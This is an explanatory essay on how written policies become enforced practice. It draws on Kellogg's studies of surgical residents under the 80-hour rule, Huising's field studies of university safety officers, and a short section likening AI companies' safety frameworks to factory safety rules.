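# How staff inside organisations turn written policies into enforced practice

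## Paper policies and the staff who enforce them

Organisations adopt many rules that their staff do not follow. A company can write a safety policy, appoint someone to run it, set aside a budget and announce it to customers and regulators, while shop-floor staff keep working as before. Sociologists call this gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling. In recoupling, a policy that existed only on paper comes to govern daily work. This often depends on people inside the organisation who point to the rule and press their colleagues to follow it.

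The gap between policy and practice persists even where senior managers want the rule to work. *Operating Room* (Kellogg, 2009), a study of surgeons and their trainees, finds this pattern in earlier research on several American workplaces. Employers set up procedures against sexual harassment, but women who had suffered it rarely reported it. Employers hired safety engineers and paid for accident prevention, but workers often kept safety problems to themselves. In surgery, only 33 per cent of training programmes kept their first-year trainees within a new 80-hour weekly limit in the year after it took effect.

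### Why organisations leave rules on paper

The standard explanation for paper policies goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argue that an organisation has to get its work done and also look like a properly run organisation of its kind, because investors, courts and government agencies support the ones that do. A company needs No Smoking signs even if no one enforces them, because without them it could be charged with negligence and, in the extreme case, the state could close the building. They say managers likewise commission economic analyses to reassure investors, though perhaps no one reads or believes them.

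General rules fit particular jobs badly, and following them takes time and money. An organisation that refuses a rule loses support, and one that follows it rigidly copes poorly with practical demands. Managers who admit that the rule does not suit the work discredit the organisation, and those who promise reform concede that the present arrangements are wrong. Decoupling avoids these problems by keeping the official rule while letting the work vary as needed. Managers protect the arrangement by leaving decisions to professionals, stating goals vaguely, collecting little data on results and turning inspection into a formality. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate, often taking credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. Staff who improvise behind the official rules may be doing the best they can with rules that do not fit.

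Their article was theoretical, and they used schools and hospitals to illustrate the argument, not to test it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) later drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations for *Faking It or Muddling Through?*. They found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded locally, without firm-wide coordination, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes just emerged. A manager who had not noticed the gap may only need to be told about it, whereas one who planned it will probably resist closing it.

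### How paper rules come into force

Policies that exist only on paper can later be put into practice, a change known as recoupling. Egels-Zandén (2014), in *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct*, followed four Chinese toy factories whose foreign buyers had codes of conduct on workers' rights. In 2004, unannounced interviews with employees away from the factories revealed that the suppliers broke most of the criteria examined and were deliberately hiding it. When he repeated the study with a similar method in 2009, they met nearly all the criteria, with the exception of working hours. Four factories in one region cannot show how common such a change is, and a larger study he cites found less improvement. Locke and colleagues examined Nike's own ratings of 800 suppliers and found that about a fifth improved over time, while 36 per cent got worse and almost half did not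 improve.

In his review of earlier research, Egels-Zandén gives three main reasons why a rule adopted for show can become binding. Outsiders may press harder and check more often, they may start asking for something more specific and measurable, or staff may gradually come to take the rule seriously. From his own cases he adds trust between supplier and buyer, and changes unrelated to the main outside pressure.

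Staff play a part in several of these routes. American employers at first responded to antidiscrimination law with symbolic gestures. When federal enforcement became stronger, they hired specialists, who over time brought practice into line. *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation* (de Bree and Stoopendaal, 2018) summarises a similar sequence described by the researcher András Tilcsik. New staff such as quality managers and compliance officers arrive with the skills to carry out a policy that others had adopted for appearances. They spread their own view of how the organisation should run until the old reasons for the gap between policy and practice no longer persuade people. Outside pressure can lead organisations to hire such staff, but it can also backfire. De Bree and Stoopendaal cite research on schools in which teachers under pressure to account for their work learned to game the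 system.

### From text to practice

In a hypothetical factory, a worn bearing on a large metal press heats up and can seize, injuring anyone nearby. The factory adopts a rule that operators must stop the press when the bearing temperature passes 90 degrees.

The first weak point is the policy's text. If a press's bearings begin to fail at 80 degrees but the policy sets a higher limit for stopping it, operators can follow the policy exactly and still get hurt. De Bree and Stoopendaal use the term means–ends decoupling for cases where staff carry out a policy thoroughly but it does little to achieve its purpose. They take the term from Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, who also see growing pressure on organisations to align their practices with their policies. Vague wording can also make a policy fail, since an instruction like "Stop the press if it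 runs unusually hot" leaves room for argument every time.

Next the factory needs a programme with gauges, training, a logbook and someone to look after them. Here the rule conflicts with other demands on the factory. If the monthly bonus still depends on tonnes pressed, operators have a reason to let the machine run. Egels-Zandén repeats a story from a Chinese garment factory whose foreign buyer wanted both limited overtime and fast delivery. The manager phoned the buyer and asked, "Do you still want your products in time?" The buyer's monitor then left the factory alone.

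When the gauge reads 93, an operator has to notice, which she will not do if the gauge is faulty or the night shift fills in the log from memory. Then she has to invoke the rule by telling her shift manager that the press is over the limit and must stop. Many people stay silent at this point, and Kellogg describes how line managers encourage this by discouraging subordinates from "naming, blaming, and claiming", a phrase from research on legal disputes for recognising a wrong, holding someone responsible and asking for a remedy. In the factory, the manager might mock the rule as the work of people who have never run a press, treat the complaint as a personality clash, or hint that complaining will hurt the operator and change nothing.

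If she speaks up anyway, the manager may stop the press or tell her to finish the order first. If he won't stop it, she needs someone else to go to, perhaps the safety officer or the plant director, and that person has to back her.

Last, someone has to record what happened. If the logbook has a column for stoppages but none for refusals, the plant director sees a month of blank pages and concludes that the bearings stayed cool. Some suppliers in the research that Egels-Zandén reviews went further, keeping two sets of books and falsifying time cards for the auditors. De Bree and Stoopendaal say a management system should work as a cycle in which managers set goals, plan measures, carry them out and compare the actual outcome with the goal. A false record makes that comparison worthless, and nobody corrects the earlier steps.

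Modest failure rates compound along this chain. Suppose the operator notices a hot bearing nine times in ten, speaks up nine times in ten when she notices, and the press is stopped nine times in ten when she speaks up. The press then stops in about 73 per cent of breaches (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The figure would probably drop with time, since an operator who has been refused once has less reason to speak up again.

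### The people who invoke the rule

The operator in this example is an internal change agent, meaning a member of an organisation who invokes a formal rule to change how people work there. She is also one of the rule's intended beneficiaries. Beneficiaries see breaches at first hand and have the most to gain, but using the rule may require them to challenge their own bosses, as in the hospitals Kellogg studied. A line manager who believes in the rule can spare them this by enforcing it, as when a shift manager stops the press.

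Specialist staff, such as personnel officers or maintenance engineers, usually know the rule or the machine better than line managers do. Kellogg notes that personnel officers have advanced employees' rights both from conviction and to increase their own power in the organisation. Newly hired professionals bring standards from their training or earlier employers, and have had less time to get used to local practices. Unlike these groups, compliance, risk and safety officers have the job of checking other people's work against a rule. A team or officer with that job is called an oversight function.

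These reformers face defenders, the people who protect the old practice. Defenders are often middle managers, whose interests may differ a good deal from those of the senior managers who adopted the rule. The shift manager with an order to finish is a defender, whatever he thinks about safety in general.

### Authority and leverage

A safety officer's title does not determine whether the press stops. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A related idea is leverage, an enforcer's ability to make others change their decisions. Some officers hold stop authority, the formal right to halt work or a release, while others may only advise against it. An officer with stop authority can still have little leverage if every halt brings an angry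 call from the plant director and she has learned to avoid those calls. A mechanic with no formal say may have plenty of leverage if nobody else can restart the press and he refuses to do so until the bearing has cooled.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority exists only at the top, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. If they are right, stop authority inside a firm amounts to a promise by its leaders not to overrule the person who holds it, and its worth depends on what they would lose by breaking that promise. The claim is weaker where a statute protects the holder's decision, because a boss who overrules it may be breaking the law.

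People low in an organisation can also have leverage. Mechanic, a sociologist writing in 1962, asked why secretaries, hospital attendants and even prison inmates hold power beyond their formal position. He traced it to their access to people, information and the practical means of getting things done, and also to coalitions, effort and the difficulty of replacing them. For the press operator, this suggests that a copy of the temperature log and two colleagues who will confirm it may help more than the wording of the rule.

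### Safety frameworks at AI companies

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted rules much like the one for the press. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or limits. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The test result corresponds to the gauge reading, and the capability threshold corresponds to the 90 degrees. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to add protections, such as stronger security or tighter limits on use, or hold the model back.

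Employees carry out most of the steps between a written policy and its enforcement. They design the tests, judge whether an unclear result reaches the policy's threshold, and write the assessment that executives read before deciding whether to release a model. The judgement is hard because a model may do badly on a test only because the testers did not find the right way to draw the ability out. Outside testers see some models, but they rarely see the internal argument about what a result means. When a deadline is close and the result is awkward, a colleague is usually best placed to object.

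Meyer and Rowan expected formal rules to have little connection to the actual work where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as in research and development units. The safety of an AI model is also hard to judge, which gives grounds for pessimism about AI companies' safety policies. But the studies in Egels-Zandén's review found that specific, measurable demands are more likely to be put into practice than general guidelines. A framework with a defined test and a named decision-maker should therefore constrain a company more than a broad pledge to act responsibly, provided that someone inside holds the company to it.

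Several kinds of evidence cover the staff who enforce policies. Field researchers have spent months inside workplaces and can show how a breach turns into an argument and who wins it, though only at a handful of sites. Statistical studies compare many firms and can show whether those with strong risk or compliance officers fare better. They can less easily show that the officers caused the difference, because firms choose whom to appoint and when. Research on speaking up examines when employees take a problem to their leaders and when they keep quiet. Interviews with AI ethics staff give the closest view of daily life in AI companies, but the interviewees have a stake in the account they give. Safety frameworks show what rights a company has granted on paper, but not whether anyone uses them. The public record, up to late 2026, covers what happened to AI safety teams and to individual members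 of their staff. It overrepresents open conflict, because an objection that a manager quietly accepts seldom reaches the press.

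## Surgical residents and the 80-hour week: two hospitals compared

Kellogg's study of surgical trainees at two American teaching hospitals gives the closest view of how staff turn a written rule into practice. She spent 15 months watching the trainees prepare for the same limit on their working hours. At one hospital, the limit came to shape the working day. At the other, the trainees who stood to benefit tried to use it, met resistance and gave up.

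The rule came from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits the hospital programmes where American doctors train after medical school. Surgical trainees, called residents, had traditionally worked 100 to 120 hours a week. From July 2003 the ACGME limited residents in every specialty to 80 hours a week and required one day in seven free of duties, both averaged over four weeks. It also capped any single stretch of work at 30 hours. A programme that broke the new rule could lose its accreditation. The profession was acting under threat of outside regulation, since campaigners had petitioned the federal workplace safety agency to set limits and a bill in Congress would have imposed them by law.

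### Compliance in the first year

The ACGME reported that in the first year 5 per cent of programmes failed to meet its standards and 3.3 per cent of the residents it surveyed exceeded 80 hours. Landrigan, Barger and colleagues found far more breaches in *Interns' Compliance With Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work-Hour Limits* (2006). They asked first-year residents (interns) every month from July 2003 to May 2004 how long they had worked. They mixed these questions with others about caffeine, car crashes and needle injuries, and never mentioned the rule. Of 1,278 interns across all specialties, 43 per cent averaged more than 80 hours a week in at least one month, and 84 per cent broke at least one of the three limits. In general surgery, interns from 43 of 64 programmes reported breaches of the 80-hour limit. The other 21 programmes make up the 33 per cent that Kellogg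 cites as compliant.

That percentage is rougher than it looks. Inside Higher Ed reported that the ACGME objected to the researchers' "zero tolerance" test, which put a whole hospital in breach if one resident was overworked. The ACGME's own inspectors asked whether an institution was in "substantial compliance". The objection has force, because one intern's bad month does not show that a programme ignores the rule. Kellogg therefore goes further than the survey allows when she describes compliance as merely ceremonial at 67 per cent of hospitals. But the survey could also have missed breaches. Hospitals with no reported breach had about 6 monthly reports each, against about 25 for the others, so some may have clean records only because they had few reports. The interns were also volunteers, about 7 per cent of those invited that year.

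The ACGME's own numbers had a worse flaw, because a resident who reported a breach put her programme's accreditation at risk, and with it her career. Even on a comparable four-week basis, Landrigan and colleagues found more than ten times as many interns in breach as the ACGME did. They also found some real change, with average weekly hours across all specialties falling from 70.7 to 66.6 and the share of monthly reports containing any breach dropping from 49 per cent in July to 38 per cent the following May.

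### Two matched hospitals and one evening meeting

Kellogg gave her two hospitals the pseudonyms Advent and Bayshore. Both were urban teaching hospitals in the same region, with unbroken accreditation and no union for surgical residents. The study included 43 surgical residents at Advent and 41 at Bayshore. The hospitals' directors of surgery introduced nearly identical programmes in July 2002, a year before the rule took effect. Kellogg arrived in April 2002 to record the old routine and stayed until June 2003. For the first eight months she spent at least 20 hours a week at each site, in operating rooms, on wards and in conferences, by day and by night.

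Surgery had a strict hierarchy. Staff surgeons, who had finished their training, brought in the patients and the revenue, and the directors had little authority over their daily work. Below the staff surgeons were the chief residents in their fifth year, then the seniors in their second to fourth years, then the interns. A small team from these ranks looked after 10 to 20 patients on a "service" such as vascular surgery. The chief made a plan for each patient and the intern carried it out. Junior residents did not ask their seniors for help with routine work. The teams kept changing because residents moved to a different service every four to eight weeks.

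Interns worked from 4 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week and spent two further nights on call, about 120 hours a week in total. Chief and senior residents worked about 100. The directors at both hospitals set up a "night float" team of three additional residents to cover the wards overnight, which cut everyone else's on-call nights from two a week to one a month. Chiefs and seniors dropped to 80 hours almost at once, and interns to about 100. Both hospitals achieved these reductions with a new rota and some extra posts.

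Cutting the last 20 hours from the interns' week depended on changing the "sign-out", the meeting at which an intern passes responsibility for patients to the resident covering the night. Traditionally, the intern warned the night resident about very sick patients but kept all the routine work. She completed the admission paperwork, prepared patients for surgery, checked on them afterwards and came in before dawn to collect their overnight measurements. Under the new programme, she would hand over any unfinished work at 6 p.m., go home by 7 and return at 6 the next morning. This would shorten her day from 17 hours to 13, and her six-day week from 102 hours to 78.

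But the night floats were seniors, so keeping to the 80-hour week depended on whether a first-year trainee would hand a list of chores to someone several years above her, and whether he would do them.

### Defenders and reformers

Staff surgeons had obvious reasons to resist. Their own hours would not fall, and they expected to have to discuss each patient with more people. More surprisingly, many chief and senior residents sided with them, even though they had just gained 20 free hours a week. They didn't mind fewer nights on call, but they objected to doing interns' work, because avoiding it was a mark of their rank. They also admired the "iron man" surgeon, who trusts no one and is the last to leave, and they believed that patients do best when one doctor follows them from admission to discharge.

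The reformers included directors, interns, and some of the chiefs and seniors. The directors wanted to keep their accreditation and hoped that shorter hours would attract better applicants. The interns were the residents the change was meant to benefit. Among chiefs and seniors, support came from residents who liked ward care, residents who would soon leave for other specialties, many of the women, and men who did not see themselves as iron men, typically because their partners expected them to share the work at home. From interviews held before the programmes began, Kellogg counted 12 of 28 chiefs and seniors in favour of the change at Advent and a larger share, 11 of 17, at Bayshore.

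Defenders prevailed at first at both hospitals. Interns tried handing over routine work in July, but most soon stopped. Defenders rewarded interns who stayed late by giving them interesting operations, including them in the group's jokes and overlooking their small mistakes. They gossiped about the others to the staff surgeons, several of whom told Kellogg that they put less effort into teaching interns who had tried to hand off work. This was a serious threat, because surgical trainees depend on those surgeons for skills and for their next job. Night floats turned up late, hurried through the patient list and rolled their eyes at requests. Defenders also told interns that details get lost whenever one doctor passes a patient to another, that surgeons learn by being present, and that everyone senior had already been through the same hardship.

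The directors supported the programme but had left the chiefs to carry it out, and many of the chiefs were defenders. The directors did not ask residents for time sheets, because the ACGME could have demanded to see them. Instead, they kept track by asking the chiefs how things were going.

Reformers at both hospitals regrouped over lunch and in the rooms where on-call residents rest. Researchers on social movements call such places "free spaces", small settings where people can talk out of sight of those with power over them. Kellogg took notes on 83 of these meetings at Advent and 66 at Bayshore. Residents swapped stories of defying the old guard, which gave them confidence that others would back them. They began to call themselves "not old school" and worked out replies to the defenders' arguments. One reply was that a whole team could provide continuity of care.

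Encouraged by this, the reformer chiefs complained to the directors, who restated the official rule, and interns began handing over work again. Defenders on the night shift accepted tasks and then pretended to forget them. One morning at Advent, nobody discovered that a patient hadn't been prepared for surgery until 7:30, when the patient was due in the operating room. Defender chiefs blamed the interns. The staff surgeons, whose schedules were now disrupted, complained angrily to the directors. Until then, about five months in, events at the two hospitals had followed a similar course.

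### Afternoon rounds at Advent

Kellogg traces the split that followed to a routine meeting. Every evening between 5 and 7 p.m., the residents on each service held "afternoon rounds" to review the day's work. At Advent these meetings sometimes became what she calls relational spaces, which combine isolation from defenders, interaction apart from the work itself, and inclusion of reformers from every rank that the new practice involves. The cafeteria tables offered isolation and interaction but not inclusion, because the members of any one team were almost never out of the operating room at the same time.

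Reformers at Advent were isolated from opponents partly by luck. The hospital had assigned residents to services at random before the year began, and in 15 of the 48 monthly line-ups on Kellogg's staffing chart, everyone on the team favoured the change. Each chief also usually held rounds in the same place, such as a conference room or a quiet corner of a ward. One intern told Kellogg that he would never have spoken up in front of the whole group, but had felt free to suggest new ways of preparing for surgery when his chief and senior were both reformers. Rounds allowed interaction because they were unhurried, and residents had always used them to talk about the day's operations and socialise a little. At Advent the chief, the day senior and the intern all attended by custom, and the night float usually joined for part of the time.

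Full attendance mattered because each person's new task depended on somebody else's. An intern who no longer came in at 4 a.m. could not write notes in the patients' charts before surgery began at 7. When one intern raised this at rounds, the night float offered to write the notes overnight but warned that he could not do so on busy nights. The chief agreed that the intern could write them later on those days. Each of the three had given something up in front of the others. A similar conversation followed when a senior admitted a patient without telling the intern, and a nurse then asked the intern about a patient he had never heard of. The team agreed that whoever admitted a patient would email the details to everyone.

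Over lunch the reformers had learned that others would join them against the old guard, and at rounds they also learned that the person on the next shift would actually do the job. They called chiefs "coaches", where defenders said "commanders", and described night floats as members of the team, where defenders called them "stopgaps". They also justified the new duties in front of everyone concerned. One chief told the night float and the intern together that the night float existed so that interns could leave, and the night float agreed. An intern who had felt guilty about handing over work told Kellogg that he was "just sticking by the rules" and no longer thought of it as a favour.

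Kellogg coded her notes on 31 of these meetings. The team identified a problem with the new division of labour in 61 per cent of them and negotiated a solution in 55 per cent, and someone offered help across ranks in 84 per cent. She recorded none of these behaviours in the lunch-table and call-room meetings at either hospital, or in the 22 rounds she noted among reformer-only teams at Bayshore.

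### What Bayshore lacked

Bayshore also had months when a service consisted entirely of reformers, but its residents held rounds in the surgical lounge, where residents from other services worked at the computers within earshot. Advent's lounge had a television and no computers, so nobody thought of it as a place to work. Bayshore's rounds covered only patient reports. Usually either the chief or the senior met the intern, and the other phoned later. When a community hospital briefly mixed residents from the two programmes, each group complained about the other's rounds. The Bayshore residents found Advent's endless, and the Advent residents thought the Bayshore residents were slackers.

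Morning notes were also a problem at Bayshore. A sympathetic night float had offered to write them, but one night she could not. The intern came in at 6 a.m., found them unfinished, tried to write them during a conference and did not finish until evening. He blamed himself, and his chief blamed him too, without asking what had happened. On another reformer-only service, an intern asked the night float to "draw labs", meaning a blood test for one patient with an infection, but the night float thought he meant the new admissions. An Advent team would have talked through such a mix-up at rounds, but at Bayshore it counted as further proof that things slip when doctors hand over work. One reformer chief concluded that the new system might be impossible in surgery.

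### How Advent settled the matter

At Advent the reformers kept handing over work, the defenders kept leaving it undone, and the staff surgeons grew angrier. Reformer chiefs could now point to teams where handovers went smoothly. The most stubborn night floats were seniors who took the night shift only once or twice a week and felt little attachment to the service, so the chiefs proposed replacing them with an intern who was then working days. The surgeons refused at first because they would lose daytime help, but they agreed ten and a half months after the programme began.

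The remaining senior on the night team no longer had fellow resisters, so he stood out if he refused, and he began accepting the work. Former defenders found that handovers were less dangerous than they had thought. Once the new pattern had settled, interns handed over routine work in 91 per cent of the 35 sign-outs that Kellogg tracked at Advent, compared with none of the 30 at Bayshore. Bayshore's reformers had proposed the same swap and met the same refusal, but they had stopped pushing, so no crisis made the surgeons reconsider.

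The way the practice spread at Advent complicates Kellogg's emphasis on meetings. Rounds gave the reformers the stamina to continue and working examples to show the surgeons, but the practice spread across the hospital only after a staffing change. That change took the strongest resisters off the night shift and gave part of the interns' work to another intern, so fewer handovers went up the ranks. The settlement came in mid-May 2003, ten and a half months after July 2002 and only about six weeks before Kellogg's fieldwork ended.

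### Countertactics at a third hospital

A united group of reformers can still divide. Kellogg (2012), in *Making the Cut*, compares Advent with a third elite teaching hospital in the same urban area, which she calls Calhoun. Calhoun began its night float programme in July 2003, just as the rule came into force. As at Advent, but not at Bayshore, its reformers met at afternoon rounds with every rank present and no defenders. Of the 16 chiefs and interns she interviewed at Calhoun, 13 supported the change, against 10 of 14 at Advent. Yet by the end of the year only three of Calhoun's 16 were consistently using the new practices, compared with all 14 at Advent. Calhoun's residents hid this by falsifying the time sheets they submitted to the ACGME.

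Kellogg attributes the collapse to a countertactic, a move by defenders to break up or discredit a group of reformers. Defenders at both hospitals targeted the men in the reform camp. They described handing over work and helping one another as feminine, sometimes putting on a high voice, and called men who did these things weak, soft or girls. They invited men who dropped the reform to the gym and gave them better operations, while excluding those who persisted. Gender suited the purpose because many people already associated teamwork and leaving on time with women, and because the men risked losing standing in surgery that came partly from being men.

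The same treatment failed at Advent, which Kellogg attributes to Advent's men feeling more secure to begin with. Three of Calhoun's eight chiefs that year were women, an unusually high number, compared with one of seven at Advent. Calhoun's women also behaved more like the high-status men. They wore the same surgical caps as those men, while Advent's women wore the kind that nurses wore. They also gave their interns nicknames and told stories of ordering staff surgeons to move over. All seven male reformers at Calhoun expressed worry about seeming feminine, but none of the six at Advent did. Calhoun's most vocal male reformer, a chief, changed his vote for a teaching award so that the women's candidate would lose, and he announced it to the other chiefs by email.

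The interns' behaviour is the best evidence that status mattered, and not just fear of punishment. After the male chiefs changed sides, Calhoun's female interns handed over work when their chief was a woman and kept it when their chief was a man. The male interns kept it either way. They came in on Saturdays even when female chiefs told them to stay at home, and several admitted staying late over paperwork that the night float could have done. If they had feared only the chief in charge, they would have handed over work under female chiefs, as the female interns did. But the comparison covers only five men and three women. Kellogg also learned of the men's anxieties through interviews, some at the end of the year, when people who had changed sides had a reason to explain themselves. She acknowledges that Calhoun's defenders may just have used the tactic more aggressively, which is hard to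 measure through interviews.

She concludes that lower-status reformers may keep their allies longer if they avoid threatening the existing hierarchy, but that hierarchy is often what they want to change.

### Cultural and political tools

In *Hot Lights and Cold Steel*, Kellogg (2010) includes confidence, identity and arguments in what she calls a cultural toolkit. She compares her fieldwork at an elite teaching hospital with earlier researchers' studies of two similar hospitals, one from the 1970s and one from the 1990s. Residents with cultural tools could come to see the old practices as unfair and still be unable to change them much. They also needed a political toolkit, meaning systems for staffing, accountability and evaluation that support the change. Such systems make reformers more optimistic that others will help, and let them coordinate and fight defenders of the old practices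 without ruining their careers.

The distinction fits the events at Advent and Bayshore. Night float posts are a staffing tool, and so was the transfer of one intern from days to nights that ended Advent's dispute. Accountability was weak at both hospitals because the directors kept no time sheets. Evaluation favoured the reform's opponents, since the staff surgeons who disliked it also decided whom to teach and recommend. An intern at Bayshore with excellent arguments for going home at 7 p.m. could still have been taught less in the operating room for doing so.

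### How much three hospitals can show

Kellogg's book *Challenging Operations* (2011) draws on all three hospitals, and two of the three failed to change.

| | Advent | Bayshore | Calhoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the programme | 2002–03 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 |
| ACGME limit in force | Not yet | Not yet | Yes |
| Main evidence | Observation and interviews | Observation and interviews | Interviews |
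| Private meetings of reformers from every rank | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result at the end of the year | Interns handed over work in 91% of sign-outs | Interns handed over work in none | 3 of 16 residents used the new practices |

The similarities between the two hospitals rule out several other explanations for their different outcomes. Advent and Bayshore had the same kind of programme, similar extra posts, supportive directors, and the same relations of authority between surgeons and residents. A shortage of reformers cannot explain Bayshore's failure, because Bayshore had proportionately more of them. It also had more female residents, who on the whole welcomed the change. Advent's programme had higher prestige, which might make a hospital more open to experiment, but Kellogg points out that Advent's reformers did not attempt the change during rounds on teams that included defenders. Practice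 therefore differed between teams within the same hospital and culture. Because chance determined who served together, this comparison within Advent is stronger evidence than the comparison between hospitals.

Even so, teams of reformers differed from mixed teams in more than privacy. Everyone on them was willing, and willing people might have made the handovers work wherever they met. The clearest finding from the random assignment is that a team needs to be free of opponents. The evidence that private meetings themselves made the difference comes mainly from Bayshore, where willing teams without them failed.

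*Making the Cut* mentions that Advent was also under extra pressure because the ACGME had scheduled a site visit there for that year. The 2009 paper does not list inspections among the characteristics it matches the two hospitals on, so Advent's surgeons may have had one more reason to give in than Bayshore's. After eight months, Kellogg cut her time at Bayshore to about five hours a week but stayed at 20 or more at Advent, so she could more easily have missed a late revival of reform at Bayshore. She acknowledges that the two groups of reformers may have differed in personality, social skill or connections.

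The gap between 91 per cent and zero is far too large to be chance, but the evidence for what caused it is weaker than it looks. The 65 sign-outs behind it establish that practice differed between the hospitals. They provide only two cases for explaining why, and Kellogg developed her theory from those same two cases instead of testing it on new ones. Reform then failed at Calhoun despite private meetings of all ranks, so she added a further condition, the security of the higher-status reformers. With three hospitals and at least two conditions, almost any outcome can be made to fit. The three cases also don't show that relational spaces are necessary, and Kellogg herself describes them as "at least one route" to change. The studies do give a detailed and plausible account of how a junior employee's use of a rule can succeed or fail, which surveys such as Landrigan's cannot supply.

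### Whether the rule was a good one

Reformers can succeed in enforcing a bad rule, and the defenders' warnings about patients could have been right whatever their motives. Early evidence favoured shorter shifts. In a 2004 study, interns on the traditional schedule made 36 per cent more serious medical errors, according to the sleep researcher Charles Czeisler in Harvard Gazette's *Interns continue to work overly long shifts, study finds* (2006). Residents' own impressions were less encouraging. *Research shows big risk with residency programs*, a trade-press article, describes a survey of 156 surgical residents in which 63 per cent thought the limits had not changed the quality of care and 26 per cent thought they had made it worse. Residents reported fewer errors from fatigue but more from miscommunication and broken continuity. At Advent, former defenders told Kellogg that patients had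 not suffered, but she could not measure this. Two large randomised trials later compared the standard limits with flexible ones that dropped the caps on shift length and the required rest between shifts. In the FIRST trial, published in 2016 and covering 117 general surgery programmes, rates of death or serious complications were almost identical, at about 9 per cent. The iCOMPARE trial found much the same for deaths among patients of 63 internal medicine programmes. Neither trial tested the 80-hour week, which both groups kept. In 2017 the ACGME retained the 80-hour average but dropped the 16-hour cap on interns' shifts that it had imposed in 2011, letting them again work 24 hours at a stretch, with up to four more for handing over patients.

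## Field studies of safety officers, brokers and new professional hires

The interns at Advent used a rule against people above them in their own chain of command. Safety and compliance officers, by contrast, have formal authority over a subject, such as radiation or waste, but the people whose work they check report to someone else and often have higher status. The most detailed accounts of how such officers manage come from an American research university with more than 500 laboratories, which the researchers call Eastern.

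Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, compared two groups of safety specialists there. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological materials such as viruses and toxins. She shadowed both groups five days a week for four months, then returned several days a month for 22 months. Her comparison covers the 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material, so both groups dealt with the same scientists. The two groups also had similar qualifications and legal duties.

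The biosafety officers and the health physicists divided up their work differently. The biosafety officers kept the expert tasks. They reviewed research plans, arranged licences, trained scientists and inspected each laboratory once a year, leaving waste and spills to contractors and laboratory staff. The health physicists did everything themselves, including the menial jobs that hospital staff call scut work. They delivered supplies, removed the waste and checked floors and sinks for contamination at least once a fortnight.

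For decades this difference had no visible consequences. In 1999 the federal Environmental Protection Agency inspected Eastern and could not tell who was responsible for what. The university agreed to build a management system that would move routine oversight from the specialists to the academic departments. The new system also gave managers a way to hear scientists' complaints. Of the 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 reached managers, but none of the seven about the health physicists did. Managers made the biosafety officers write down procedures that had rested on the officers' own judgement, then handed much of the oversight to the departments. They gave the disposal of contaminated needles and glass to the health physicists, who agreed in return for more staff and money.

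### Authority won through menial work

Health physicists and biosafety officers both required scientists to keep laboratory doors shut. Scientists hated the rule because they went in and out all day with their hands full. When a health physicist found a door open, he let the researchers complain, agreed that the rule was a nuisance and told them that it still applied. One researcher promised to try, and over the next two days he put his head round the door and waved. The biosafety officers enforced the same rule with a reprimand at the annual inspection and did not know how much people resented it. The complaints went to the departments' new safety coordinators, who asked which regulation required closed doors. The biosafety officers admitted that none did, and the university dropped their rule and replaced the signs.

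The health physicists had what Huising calls relational authority, the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily. They earned some of it through favours. When a professor lost space during building work, they lent him their own laboratory and moved his refrigerators, and in return he gave them information about his colleagues. They also corrected mistakes on the spot. One found a contaminated needle in the wrong container, told the researcher to sort out the bag, left her the right supplies and arranged new training within a week. They learned where to look by visiting often. A health physicist with 40 years at Eastern went more often to laboratories that were close to publishing, because tense people make mistakes.

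The work lowered the health physicists' status. A professor introduced one of them to his laboratory as a man who had come "to tell you about some bullshit". The biosafety officers wore office clothes and thought of themselves as the scientists' peers, but the scientists did not see them that way.

Huising measured complaints and what managers did about them. She did not measure whether the health physicists' laboratories were safer, and neither group had an accident record to compare. Fewer complaints can come from better compliance or from gentler enforcement. The health physicists overlooked some small breaches and did not record many that they corrected, so the university could not learn from those. Their good relations with scientists also protected their rules from scrutiny. Scientists reasonably asked why doors had to be closed if the radioactive material was already locked in a refrigerator,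 but the question never reached a manager.

The materials may also explain part of the difference. A Geiger counter detects most radioactive spills, and the hazard fades with time, whereas biological material can multiply and some of its dangers are unknown. Huising points out that safety groups at other universities divide the work in various ways, so the materials did not determine the arrangement at Eastern. The materials could still have made a health physicist's advice easier to demonstrate at the bench.

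### Relational regulation

The departmental coordinators were in a weaker position than either group of specialists. Huising and Silbey (2011) followed them as part of a fieldwork project that ran from 2001 to 2007, reported in *Governing the gap*. They had to inspect laboratories and persuade scientists to fix problems, but most knew little about particular hazards, and the specialists saw them as intruders and would not teach them. The coordinators had to check whether scientists stored chemicals "appropriately", a word the inspection checklist did not define. City rules required clear corridors but specified no width, even though an inspector who judged a corridor too cluttered could empty the building and interrupt every experiment in it.

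A senior administrator set up weekly meetings where the coordinators could air their grievances. They also used the meetings to pool information on questions such as what scientists could pour down a laboratory sink. A biosafety specialist told them to sterilise blood with bleach, but also said that bleach could not go down the drain. A coordinator's spouse knew that a 10 per cent bleach solution was strong enough. Several scientists believed that tanks in the basement purified whatever they poured away, and one coordinator asked a contact in the facilities department whether this was true. One old building had once had a treatment plant, and some buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips, but later renovations had removed or disconnected many of them. Scientists who moved to other buildings had kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues.

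The coordinators pressed for one rule that everybody could follow, and stickers listing 11 kinds of substance that scientists could pour away went up above sinks across the university. Huising and Silbey call this way of working relational regulation. Its practitioners share accounts of where rule and practice diverge, ask anyone who might know, piece together the conflicting answers and settle on a workable arrangement. They aim to keep the work close to the rule but accept that it will never match exactly.

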